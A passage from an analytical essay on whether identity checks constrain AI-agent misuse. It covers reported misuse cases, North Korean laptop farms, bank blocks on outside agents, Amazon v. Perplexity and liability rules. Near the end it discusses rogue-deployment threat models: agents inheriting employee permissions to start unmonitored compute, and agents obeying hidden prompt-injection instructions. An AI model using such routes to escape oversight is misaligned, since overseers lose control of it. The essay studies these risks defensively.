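2. The agent inherits the accounts that come with that identity.
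3. Therefore the agent's own inability to pass a KYC check doesn't limit the harm.

This reconstruction of the argument leaves aside agents that exceed their principal's instructions. Both premises are largely true, and the conclusion follows from them, but it concerns only what the agent can't do. A KYC check also affects the person who supplies the identity.

### Where misusers get their accounts

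AI developers publish reports on customers they have banned for misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people used their own accounts, bought access from resellers, or stole it.

Some people who misuse AI models subscribe to them. One Claude subscriber, probably a consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service, used the model to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished platform ran on other models, so the ban didn't affect it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia, using both hand-typed prompts and an automated chatbot. OpenAI banned the network's ChatGPT accounts. In August 2026 it also banned the accounts of a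 scam operation in the Cambodian city of Poipet and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

Other attackers use stolen access. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used AI agents to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The campaign ran for a month, entirely on other people's API keys. Anthropic also describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They took AI keys from several organisations they broke into and used one for about three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain.

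A third route is to buy access through a reseller. One account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so Anthropic could learn little from the name on the account about who was typing.

These cases show that people who misuse AI can get accounts. They are weaker evidence about know-your-customer (KYC) checks, because an AI account often requires much less proof of identity than a bank account. Several of the accounts Anthropic banned used a disposable or randomly generated email address.

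One case in the same report does involve KYC. A Russian-speaking criminal group automated sign-ups at exchanges and marketplaces, got through their identity verification, and kept the verified accounts for later use. It also tricked people into completing a genuine KYC check on a lookalike site, then took over the verified session. The provider had correctly matched a real document to its owner, but this didn't stop the group from using the session afterwards.

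There is also a trade in invented people. The case studies from Anthropic (2025) include AI-powered services that supply synthetic identities.

### The North Korean remote workers

In the best-documented precedent, North Korea has sent thousands of skilled IT workers abroad to take remote jobs under other people's names. Their wages help to fund its weapons programmes. Sanctions bar them from these jobs, so, much like an AI agent, they can do the work but can't pass an employer's or a bank's checks as themselves.

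The workers solve this problem with helpers in the United States. A helper typically receives the laptop the employer sends its new hire, keeps it at home, and lets the overseas worker control it remotely. Prosecutors call a home with many such laptops a laptop farm. The figures below come from the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) and three Justice Department sources: *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*, and a November 2025 announcement.

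| Defendants | Identities used | US employers | Money brought in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | 68, stolen | 309 | More than $17 million | 102 months in prison |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | At least 80, stolen | More than 100 | More than $5 million | 108 and 92 months in prison |
| Alexander Travis, Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay | Their own three | Not stated | About $1.28 million | 12 months in prison for Travis; all three forfeit money |
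| Oleksandr Didenko | Stolen and sold; number not stated | 40 | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Guilty plea |

These cases involve borrowed, bought and stolen identities. Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay let overseas workers use their identities to write false résumés, pass vetting and open bank accounts. Didenko stole Americans' identities and sold them to overseas workers. Most of the people whose identities Chapman and the Wangs used had no part in the scheme.

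Workers could also use one identity at several companies. In Chapman's case, they used 68 identities at 309 companies, an average of more than four companies per identity.

Several of these helpers also acted as money mules, people who let criminal funds pass through their accounts. Employers paid the workers' wages directly into Chapman's own accounts, and she sent the proceeds abroad. The Wangs set up shell companies with no staff or business and opened financial accounts for them. According to the Justice Department, these accounts received millions of dollars from employers, much of which then went overseas. In 2025, investigators seized 29 accounts used to launder money from the remote-work scheme and found only tens of thousands of dollars in them.

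It's unclear how far the North Korean precedent applies to AI agents. North Korea has a government's resources for finding helpers, and its workers are people who can chat convincingly with a manager or learn a cover story. A lone fraudster with an agent has fewer contacts but also needs less help. The agent needs no wage and no laptop kept in someone's home, and a fraudster willing to use their own name needs no helper.

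The two groups already overlap. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how the company banned ChatGPT accounts linked to suspected deceptive employment schemes for IT workers.

### What the agent inherits

Anthropic lists "cover" among the benefits of a stolen AI credential, because the provider attributes any activity under that credential to its owner. The French-speaking hacktivist used this cover by mixing the campaign's traffic with the real customers' traffic.

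Agents can also do a lot with access once they have it. After breaking into a software provider, one ShinyHunters affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. The tokens were enough to gain access without going through the organisations' original checks on their employees.

Access to a person's accounts doesn't give an agent a body, however. In April 2026 Anthropic found a studio in China using Claude to run dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude couldn't make the live video calls that suspicious users might want, so the studio hired gig workers to make them. It mixed in roughly one real person for every three AI personas.

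The North Korean schemes faced the same difficulty. Travis and Salazar appeared in person for drug tests on the workers' behalf, and some employers also required fingerprints.

An agent can keep using a person's account until the service checks that person's identity again. Repeating the check is most effective against stolen accounts and least effective against people who misuse their own. If a bank requires a new face scan before a large transfer, someone misusing their own account can provide it in seconds. Someone using a stolen account may be unable to, and someone using a borrowed account has to ask the owner to do the scan.

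### Knowing, paid and deceived helpers

The Justice Department refers to "witting and unwitting third parties" in the remote-worker schemes. Dividing them into three groups is more useful for judging what an identity check can do: people who understand the scheme, people who take money without asking many questions, and people who have been misled.

A knowing helper understands what the identity or account is for. Kejia Wang travelled to China in 2023 to meet people involved in the scheme, including a former classmate whom he knew to be from North Korea, and went on to supervise at least five other helpers. A KYC check won't stop someone like this, who has real documents and will answer the bank's questions with a prepared lie, so the main restraint is fear of prison.

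A paid helper may know only part of the scheme. According to the Justice Department, Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay knew that the workers were outside the United States, but that does not mean they knew where the money would end up. Prosecutors said the three saw the arrangement as "easy money". *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) describes an FBI warning that North Korean workers look for Americans "facing financial stress" and offer them ordinary-sounding gigs, such as hosting a laptop or attending an interview. The workers may pose as Chinese nationals or as Eastern Europeans displaced by war. A bank's checks are more likely to work on a helper like this than on Wang, because asking why a stranger needs the account may lead the helper to wonder too.

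A deceived helper believes something false about the task. The people whose KYC sessions the Russian-speaking group captured thought they were verifying themselves for their own purposes. A person can also work for a misuser for months without knowing it. The Russian operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* ran a supposed think tank in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the think tank's local employees didn't know they worked for a Russian group.

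Deceived helpers know the least about who was behind the request, so they can tell investigators little. But they have a strong reason to complain once they discover the deception, and a complaint can get an account closed within a day. Paid and knowing helpers have less reason to complain because they would be reporting themselves.

The same categories apply when an agent makes the request itself, rather than a person using one, and the helper may never learn that the client is software. The FBI's examples suggest that a plausible story and prompt payment are often enough to get someone's help, and an agent can provide both.

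### What it costs to use somebody else's name

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks rarely block a determined misuser, but they do leave the misuser to choose between using their own name and somebody else's. Using their own name costs nothing extra but leads investigators to them. Somebody else's name costs money and involves an accomplice or a victim who might talk.

The prosecutions give a rough idea of how much helpers are paid. Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay received at least $59,000 between them, about 5% of the salaries the scheme earned. The Wangs and four other US helpers received nearly $700,000, or about 14% of the revenue in their case. People running a profitable fraud can easily afford that. Needing a helper could still deter someone whose scheme earns little, or who doesn't know where to find one.

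North Korean workers have probably been paying Americans more for their help as employers check more. The FBI advisory that Greig describes lists a growing range of services that the workers buy, including appearing on camera, verifying fraudulent identities and giving fingerprints. Stricter checks may also have kept the workers out of some places. In the Chapman case, they tried to get jobs at two US government agencies and generally failed, though the IRS doesn't say which checks stopped them.

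### Who the trail leads to

A verified account gives investigators a person to start with. When a court sentenced two more laptop hosts to 18 months each, the Justice Department counted these as the seventh and eighth such sentences in five months. Greig reports that in September 2026, agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices.

But investigators tend to get no further than the helper. Eight other people charged in the Wang case were still at large when the Wangs' sentences were announced in April 2026. When a credential is stolen, investigators first reach the victim, who may have to show that someone else was using the account.

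Tracing is also slow. Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay lent their identities from about September 2019 to November 2022 and pleaded guilty three years later, in November 2025. In one ShinyHunters intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. If a harm takes hours and can't be undone, a name on file mainly helps to punish someone afterwards and to deter people who expect to be caught. It does little to deter a foreign government's employee, who may never enter a country that would arrest them.

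Closing an account works faster, but only if the person misusing it can't easily get another. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave researchers covert access to AI models, including some working to make a virus more transmissible. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. A stronger identity check would have made each return harder.

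Anthropic thinks that knowing the customer matters for some kinds of misuse. In biology, the same request can serve vaccine research or weapons research, so a filter that reads only the request can't reliably judge the user's intent. The company concludes that safeguards in this area will need evidence about the account and the institution behind it, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities through programmes for trusted users. This is a good reason to reject the strongest version of the misuse argument, which holds that identity is irrelevant once a person is involved. But the check would need to cover much more than a passport, since a scientist at a weapons laboratory would have a valid one.

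### Moltbook and the number of accounts per person

Identity checks can also limit how many accounts one person holds. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had no such checks and had about 1.5 million registered agents in early 2026. The cloud security company Wiz found that the site had left its database open to anyone, and reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 agents each.

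Moltbook did not limit how fast someone could register agents, so a short program could have created millions. A few people with a simple script could account for most of the registrations, so the average of 88 agents per owner may be a poor guide to how many a typical owner had. Moltbook also did not check that the 17,000 owners were all different people. It had no way to confirm that an "agent" was an AI, and people could post as one.

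Even the link between an agent and its owner was unreliable. The exposed data included agents' login tokens, and anyone with an agent's token could act as that agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that weak verification and exposed credentials together made impersonation easy to scale and left identities ambiguous.

A KYC check at sign-up would have given Moltbook a reliable count of owners. It wouldn't have reduced the number of agents unless Moltbook also set a limit per person, because one verified owner can run a hundred agents. A limit without the check would fail too, since anyone could sign up again with another email address.

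The number of accounts that misusers collect seems to depend on how much proof each account requires. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in one of two pools to harvest Claude's answers for training Alibaba's own models. Disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards helped them hide who they were. The Wangs' scheme, which needed real Americans' identities to satisfy employers, used about 80 identities over more than three years. The two operations had different aims and budgets, so the difference in numbers doesn't measure what identity checks achieve. But a misuser who needs thousands of bank accounts has to find thousands of people whose identities can be borrowed or stolen, and an agent that fills in forms well doesn't remove that need.

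## The case that the barrier has moved from opening an account to using it

Someone who lets an agent use their bank account has already passed the bank's KYC check. The bank can still refuse to deal with the agent, and in October 2026 several large banks announced that they were doing so. The software they were turning away had a real customer's correct password and was often acting at that customer's request.

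This suggests that providers, which used to care mainly about who owned an account, now also want to know who is operating it. KYC confirms only who the owner is, so an agent can be blocked even when the owner wants it to act. No bank has put it in quite these terms. This is an inference from what the banks did and from the "Know Your Agent" proposals mentioned earlier.

"Moved" slightly overstates the change, because banks have kept the old check and added another. The new check is meant to establish whether a person or a program is using the account, rather than the customer's legal name. A bank that wants to keep agents out usually has to guess from how the visitor behaves.

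### A month of restrictions

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send emails and book travel. *"You don't want rogue agents"* (Hong, 2026) describes how users can connect their financial accounts to Muse through Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to other apps. Muse then gives guidance based on their balances, transactions and investments. Some banks had already welcomed this kind of access. In August, the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, although users had to approve trades and the assistants couldn't make payments or withdraw money.

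On October 13, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let outside agents log in to customer accounts or act on them. A spokesperson told Hong that JPMorgan refuses access when it detects an outside agent trying to get in with a customer's credentials. The policy therefore blocks only the agents that JPMorgan detects.

Bank of America said on October 14 that it was limiting agents' access to deposits. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that the limits will last until the bank has worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. The bank also wants a human to approve any money leaving an account. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to customer accounts or carry out transactions on its digital platforms. The broker Charles Schwab took a similar position that week. PYMNTS's *Big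 Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week, which is a small number for a company of its size. Either few customers had tried to use Muse there, or some attempts got through unnoticed.

In *Scoop* (Axios, October 22, 2026), Mills reported that major US banks were finding outside agents operating inside customer accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent permission and a login, which breaks most banks' rules. In others, agents phoned call centres or seemed to act independently of the user's instructions.

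The second group of cases matters more, but the evidence for it is thinner. Mills relies on unnamed sources. They said Morgan Stanley had started blocking outside agents, but a spokesperson for the bank told her it had not observed rogue agents accessing its platforms. Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Bankers also use "rogue" loosely. An agent that logs in and checks a balance for its principal has broken the bank's rules, but it is doing what its principal authorised.

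Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) announced its own block on October 27. 凤凰网's *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026), a Chinese article based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a memo in which two senior RBC executives told staff the reasons for the block, which were that agents might act beyond what customers expect and that the bank might face legal liability. The next day an RBC spokesperson said the block covered direct access to "authenticated RBC digital properties", as BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) reports. These pages are behind the login, so RBC is refusing agents that have a working password. BMO, another large Canadian bank, said it didn't permit agents on its digital properties either.

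JPMorgan then extended its restrictions to cards. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal story of November 13, says the bank blocks agents from shopping with credit card numbers that customers have given them. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citi. Two banks that keep agents away from their accounts had therefore, at least in practice, let them spend on their cards. One reason may be that a card has a credit limit and an established process for disputing charges.

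One way around the card block is Stripe's single-use virtual card, which gets agents' purchases through. Merchants complain that it counts as a commercial card, which costs them more to accept, but a higher fee is a much weaker obstacle than a refused payment.

These restrictions might not stop the $40 server purchase either, because an agent that orders the server through the user's cloud account never visits the bank's website or sees a card number. To stop the purchase at the point of use, the cloud provider would have to ask who was operating the account, but the October and November restrictions came from banks and a broker.

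### Deposits as a second motive

Besides security, banks might have a financial reason to dislike outside agents. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, on what would happen if assistants automatically moved people's idle cash to accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. The average US checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings.

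Some of the banks are also building rival tools. PYMNTS mentions a JPMorgan service called Smart Cash, which will move customers' spare money, and a Schwab product called Charley.

The security worries may still be sincere, since a bank could reasonably fear both a faulty agent and one that is very good at moving deposits. But a bank that blocks agents partly to protect cheap deposits might keep the block after the security problem was solved, or drop it for a developer that agreed to leave deposits alone. The October announcements are therefore good evidence that banks can and will refuse an agent with valid credentials, but weaker evidence of how dangerous those agents are.

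### What read-only access still allows

Mills says most banks have approved read-only access or are moving towards it. They have long allowed it for budgeting apps such as Quicken. Citi's customers can still share account information with certain open banking providers, companies that pass bank data to other apps with the customer's permission. JPMorgan says it supports this kind of sharing too.

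With read-only access, a bank doesn't have to make the difficult judgement of whether the customer wanted what an agent requests. It can allow every request to read and refuse every request to pay. If an agent looks up a balance without being asked, the customer may lose some privacy but doesn't lose any money.

When an agent can't move money itself, the customer can still do it. Suppose an agent with read-only access notices $10,000 sitting idle and recommends a transfer, and the customer logs in and makes it. If the recommendation was good, the customer benefits, though the bank doesn't. But if somebody had tampered with the agent, the customer has made a transfer for a fraudster while passing every one of the bank's checks. Banks already face this problem in telephone scams, where the victim makes the payment personally.

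### Why banks can't tell whose idea a transfer was

Mills's sources say that many banks largely cannot tell whether a user is directing an agent's activity. One executive told her that the bank struggled to tell agents apart, and to distinguish an agent the customer had authorised from a rogue one that had got into the account.

Suppose a bank sees someone log in with the right password and send $900 to a new payee, with clicks that are too even to be human. At least four things could have happened:

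- The customer told an agent to pay a plumber $900.
- The customer told the agent to pay $90, and it made a mistake.
- The agent read a web page on which an attacker had hidden instructions, and it followed them.
- The agent found the password in a file, and the customer knows nothing about it.

The bank's records could look identical in all four cases. The cases differ in what the customer and the agent said to each other, if anything, and any such conversation took place outside the bank's systems. The bank could phone the customer, but not for every payment, and in the second case the customer may truthfully say "yes, I asked it to pay the plumber" before noticing the amount.

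Even the easier job of spotting agents produces many false alarms when most logins are human. Suppose a bank has 10 million logins a day, 1% of them by agents, and a detector that catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of humans. It will flag 95,000 agent logins and 99,000 human ones, so more than half the flagged logins are human. If one agent session in a thousand does something the customer didn't want, about 95 of those sessions will be among the 194,000 flagged. These figures are invented, but harmful sessions will be hard to find whenever they are rare and look like harmless ones.

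This probably explains why the banks chose such blunt rules. A bank that can't pick out the 95 bad sessions may prefer to exclude every agent it notices, even though this annoys some customers who only wanted a bill paid. If it could pick them out, it would have little security reason to turn away the rest.

### What better delegation would settle

If agents identified themselves, the detector would be unnecessary for honest traffic. Meta told Hong that it is developing a standard for this, called Poppy, with Sierra, which makes customer service AI agents. Sierra says the standard covers how an agent identifies itself, obtains the customer's consent and deals with businesses, whatever the task. The tokens and signed mandates described earlier would add evidence of what the customer had agreed to.

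| Design | What the bank could learn | What would remain unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The agent identifies itself | Software is acting, and which developer made it | Whether the customer asked for this action |
| A token names the customer and the agent | The customer let this agent in, with these permissions | Whether the customer wants this use of the permissions |
| A signed mandate sets limits in advance | The customer agreed to a maximum price, a payee or an expiry time | Whether a payment inside the limits is a good or intended one |
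| The customer approves each payment on a separate screen | The customer agreed to this amount and this payee | Whether the customer understood the payment, or somebody had deceived them |

Each design in the table gives the bank stronger evidence of intent than the one above it, and most also demand more of the customer. The last design requires the customer to be awake and paying attention, which removes much of the reason for having an agent. Bank of America favors this approach, as it wants a human to approve money leaving an account. By August, Scalable Capital had adopted a similar approach, requiring users to approve trades.

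All four designs also work only if the agent uses them, and an agent running in the user's own browser can bypass them. A bank could require tokens from every agent and treat undeclared ones as intruders, which would give honest developers a reason to cooperate. This requirement wouldn't do much about an agent that has stolen a password, since that agent gains nothing by declaring itself.

Still, the designs would help a good deal with the plumber's bill. A mandate limited to $100 would stop the $900 payment in the second case and probably in the third, and the agent in the fourth case would have no mandate to show. The remaining mistakes and tricks would have to fit within the $100 limit, and most banks could tolerate those.

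### Amazon v. Perplexity

A company that wants to keep agents out can also sue. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that shops in the user's Amazon account. Amazon brought the case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It had already tried to keep Comet out by other means and failed, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

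According to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026), Amazon objected that Comet didn't disclose when an agent was shopping on a person's behalf, and that it sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to stretch a law against breaking and entering to cover something quite different.

In March 2026 the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case proceeds. The court thought Amazon was likely to show that Perplexity lacked authorisation, because Amazon had not given any and the customers' permission was not enough.

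On August 4 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the reasoning. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond it, obtained information from a protected computer, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The judges based their decision on the word "accessed", which they read as entering a computer system. They also read the statute's "whoever" as meaning a person rather than a software tool. On that reading, the user entered Amazon's system, with the assistant's help.

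Comet's design mattered a great deal to this result. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. The user's machine then passes the resulting clicks to Amazon, so Perplexity never communicates directly with Amazon's servers. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak. Amazon had argued, for example, that the assistant might not find customers the best price.

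A request for rehearing failed in September, so the decision stands in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers, but courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

The ruling also leaves several questions open. The judges assessed who was likely to win on an early record, and the case continues in the lower court. They ruled only on the two anti-hacking laws and said nothing final about contract or tort, the law of civil wrongs. They allowed that the answer might differ for an agent with more autonomy or one under closer control by its developer. It might also differ if the developer's servers contact the website directly, which could affect many products because some agents run their browser in the developer's data centre rather than on the user's laptop. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court avoided deciding whether Perplexity had authorisation by deciding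 who had accessed Amazon.

The ruling's wording is also narrower than a general permission for agents. Cooley quotes the judges as saying that the user got the assistant's help "to carry out specific acts" on Amazon's site. It is harder to say that of an agent that buys something its user never mentioned. If the user accessed the site only through the acts they directed, someone else may have accessed it through the acts they didn't direct, and the court did not have to decide who.

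### Kerr's agency test and the platforms' case

Orin Kerr, a legal scholar who works on computer crime, wrote about the case in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026), shortly after the judges heard argument in June. He has proposed a different test for shared accounts. As the trade news site Forkast summarises it, a person using someone else's login is authorised only while acting strictly as the agent of the user who shared it. Someone who asks a friend to log in and print a concert ticket has authorised the friend to do that, but not to stay logged in and look through old messages.

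Applied to software, the test would distinguish cases that a password check treats the same. A shopping agent would be authorised to compare prices for its user. If its developer also had it copy prices from the user's session into a database for the developer's own purposes, that copying would be unauthorised. The agent would also be unauthorised to rent a server for a copy of itself.

The platforms' case rests on who owns the computers. Amazon owns its servers and bears some of the cost when things go wrong, so on this view it should decide who may use them. Amazon argued that authorisation is personal to the human account holder, who can't pass it on to another company's software. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises a precedent for this argument, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that a website can withdraw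 a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their logins, and that continuing after a formal demand to stop violates the CFAA.

The August ruling left that precedent in place. The judges said Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. This is a rather weak distinction for so much to depend on, because a developer can move an agent's browser from a data centre to a laptop without changing anything the customer or the website would care about.

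If the platforms were entirely right, a website could make a customer's software legally count as a hacking tool by sending its maker a letter. Forkast mentions a brief in which the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned that a broad reading of the law could chill digital journalism and research. But rejecting the platforms' position entirely would leave a bank with only contracts and its own engineers to protect it against an agent it had good reason to distrust.

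Kerr's test seems the better fit for an agent that exceeds its instructions, because it treats only the excess as unauthorised. But it is hard for banks to apply, because it depends on whom the agent was acting for, which they say they can't see. A bank has a few seconds to decide about a $900 payment, whereas a court can order both sides to hand over their logs and take a year to read them.

### Contract terms and technical blocks

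The August ruling does not require websites to serve agents. Amazon or a bank can still forbid agents in its terms, close the accounts of customers who use them, and try to block them by technical means.

Terms of use bind the customer more easily than the developer. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that Amazon's conditions on agents apply to Amazon users who deploy one, not to third parties such as Perplexity. Amazon at first suspended customers' accounts, then changed its mind. A shop has good reason to prefer suing another company to punishing its own customers. A bank may feel the same way, although Mills reports that several are now rewriting their terms. A developer that never agreed to the terms might still face a tort claim, for instance for encouraging customers to break them.

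The ruling may also expose users to penalties under the CFAA, which can be criminal as well as civil. McCarthy (2026) discusses this worry in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. If the user is the person who enters the site, then a user who sends in an agent after the site has prohibited it is an obvious person to accuse.

Banks can block agents more easily than shops can, because a customer will put up with a face scan before a large transfer but probably not before buying batteries. Unless the customer is there to help, the scan stops an agent even if the bank hasn't detected it.

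### Who pays when the customer didn't mean it

If an agent pays a plumber $900 instead of $90 and the plumber won't return the money, somebody has to bear the loss. Bank of America gave this as its reason for limiting access, and RBC's memo also mentioned liability.

In the US, Regulation E protects consumers against electronic transfers from their bank accounts that they didn't authorise. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it. This exception fits agents closely, which is a concern for customers who use them. The official commentary gives the example of someone who lends a bank card to a relative, who then withdraws more than agreed. The customer bears the whole loss until they tell the bank that the relative may no longer use the card.

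If an agent is like the relative, the customer pays the $900. But the regulation refers to a "person", and an agent isn't one. A court might treat the developer as the person who received the password, or treat the agent as a tool and the mistake as the customer's own. The customer pays either way. A better argument for the customer is that an attacker who manipulated the agent in effect stole the access, which would restore the protection for unauthorised transfers.

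Credit cards give customers more protection. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, and defines unauthorised use as use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. A cardholder who typed their card number into a shopping agent has probably given it apparent authority, at least from the shop's point of view. That makes JPMorgan's card block easier to understand, since the bank would otherwise have to argue about authority in each disputed purchase.

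Banks' own guarantees don't obviously cover an agent's mistakes. In *Always Practice Safe Banking*, RBC promises to reimburse losses from several kinds of unauthorised transaction, including those where the customer was a victim of fraud, theft or coercion, and those that happen after the customer has warned the bank that somebody may know the password. A loss caused by an agent that the customer gave access to, and that then misread an instruction, doesn't fit any of these cases well.

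Perplexity won by arguing that the user is the one acting when an agent clicks. That argument also tends to push losses onto customers, because the person acting looks like the natural one to pay for a wrong click. The IAPP article makes a related point, citing the basic rule that a principal is liable for an agent's conduct. The Ninth Circuit was interpreting a hacking statute, so its ruling does not settle questions about payments. But after telling websites that the customer is in charge of the agent, developers may find it awkward to claim that nobody was in charge when money goes missing.

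It is harder to decide who should pay for an agent's mistakes. The developer can best make the agent more reliable, the bank can best delay a strange payment, and the customer can best set a sensible limit. A bank that had to pay for every mistake would have a strong reason to ban agents altogether, while developers would have too little reason to fix the mistakes if customers paid for all of them. Signed limits could make it workable to split the losses. The customer might bear losses from payments within the limits they had signed, and the bank might bear losses from payments it let through outside those limits.

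### What regulators plan

US regulators have mostly watched so far. Albu reports, citing a person familiar with the discussions, that Wall Street executives have talked to the Federal Reserve about the spread of agents in banking. The Fed declined to comment. Regulators are privately pleased that banks have imposed limits, and officials think the law may need to define more clearly how a customer authorises an autonomous system and who is liable when something goes wrong.

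The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how banks and payment firms treat their customers, is planning a framework for payments by agents. It starts from somewhat different law, the Payment Services Regulations 2017, under which a payment counts as authorised only if the customer consented to it. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment, and a record that someone used the right credentials does not necessarily prove consent. But a customer who was grossly negligent with a password can lose the right to a refund, and a bank might well argue that giving the password to an agent was grossly negligent.

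The UK also lets outside companies start a payment without taking the customer's password. Firms with the FCA's permission can send a payment request to the customer's bank, and the customer approves it with the bank. The bank can refuse such a firm access only for good reasons, such as suspected fraud. An agent's developer could get that permission or work through a firm that has it. This deals fairly well with the problem of stolen or borrowed passwords.

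Relying on consent works less well when an agent acts while the customer is asleep. Consent to a single $90 payment is easy to record. But if a customer has told an agent to "keep the bills paid", the FCA would have to decide whether that instruction covers a bill the customer would have disputed.

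## The objection that a rogue agent may already hold someone's credentials

An agent that pays its user's bills needs lasting access to their bank account, and it still has that access if it starts pursuing goals that nobody authorised. The claim under test concerns agents with no human behind them, such as a copy of a model with no account and nobody to lend it one. But an agent may also have no human behind it in the sense that its user would be appalled by what it is doing, and such an agent may have the user's password, payment card and cloud key.

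The objection, which is a reconstruction, runs as follows:

1. An agent that goes rogue was usually working for somebody first.
2. An agent at work has whatever credentials its principal gave it.
3. A KYC check normally takes place when an account opens, so it doesn't hinder an agent that uses an existing account.
4. Therefore identity checks do little to stop an agent at the moment it goes rogue.

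The first premise seems right, because a model can't act until somebody runs it and connects it to tools. Even the stray copy must have reached its unwatched computer somehow, quite possibly through somebody's account. But the conclusion only covers how the trouble starts, not how long the agent could carry on.

Employers have long faced a similar problem with staff. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a scheming AI, one that secretly pursues its own ends, to a human insider. It cites guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, which treats capability, opportunity and motivation as necessary precursors of harmful behaviour. Checking an employee's passport on the first day does little to address any of these. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) calls for AI developers to make separate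 arguments about misbehaving models and rogue employees.

The comparison fails once access ends, because a dismissed employee still has a passport, a bank account and a phone, while an agent that loses its principal's credentials may have nothing left. This suggests a reply to the objection, again a reconstruction: a principal can limit, log and revoke borrowed access, so an agent may still need its own identity to keep operating independently.

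### METR's assessment of agents inside AI companies

An AI company's own agents probably have the best starting position, since they work close to the company's chips and model weights. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran the assessment between February 16 and March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI internally.

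METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

An agent could get computing power without opening an account. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that agents in technology companies often inherit the permissions of the employee who runs them. An agent could therefore take roughly as much computing power as that employee could. The METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude, and found that an agent might start enough unmonitored computing to run about one copy of a leading model. An outsider would have to pass a provider's checks and then pay about $11,700 a month,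 at the price assumed earlier.

The employee's permissions also limit what the agent can do. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people had to approve any access to the model weights, so an agent with one employee's permissions still needed someone else's approval. As of May 2026, Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Meta had none that 80,000 Hours knew of. The rule applies whether a person or an agent is asking, so it can limit an agent that already holds an employee's credentials.

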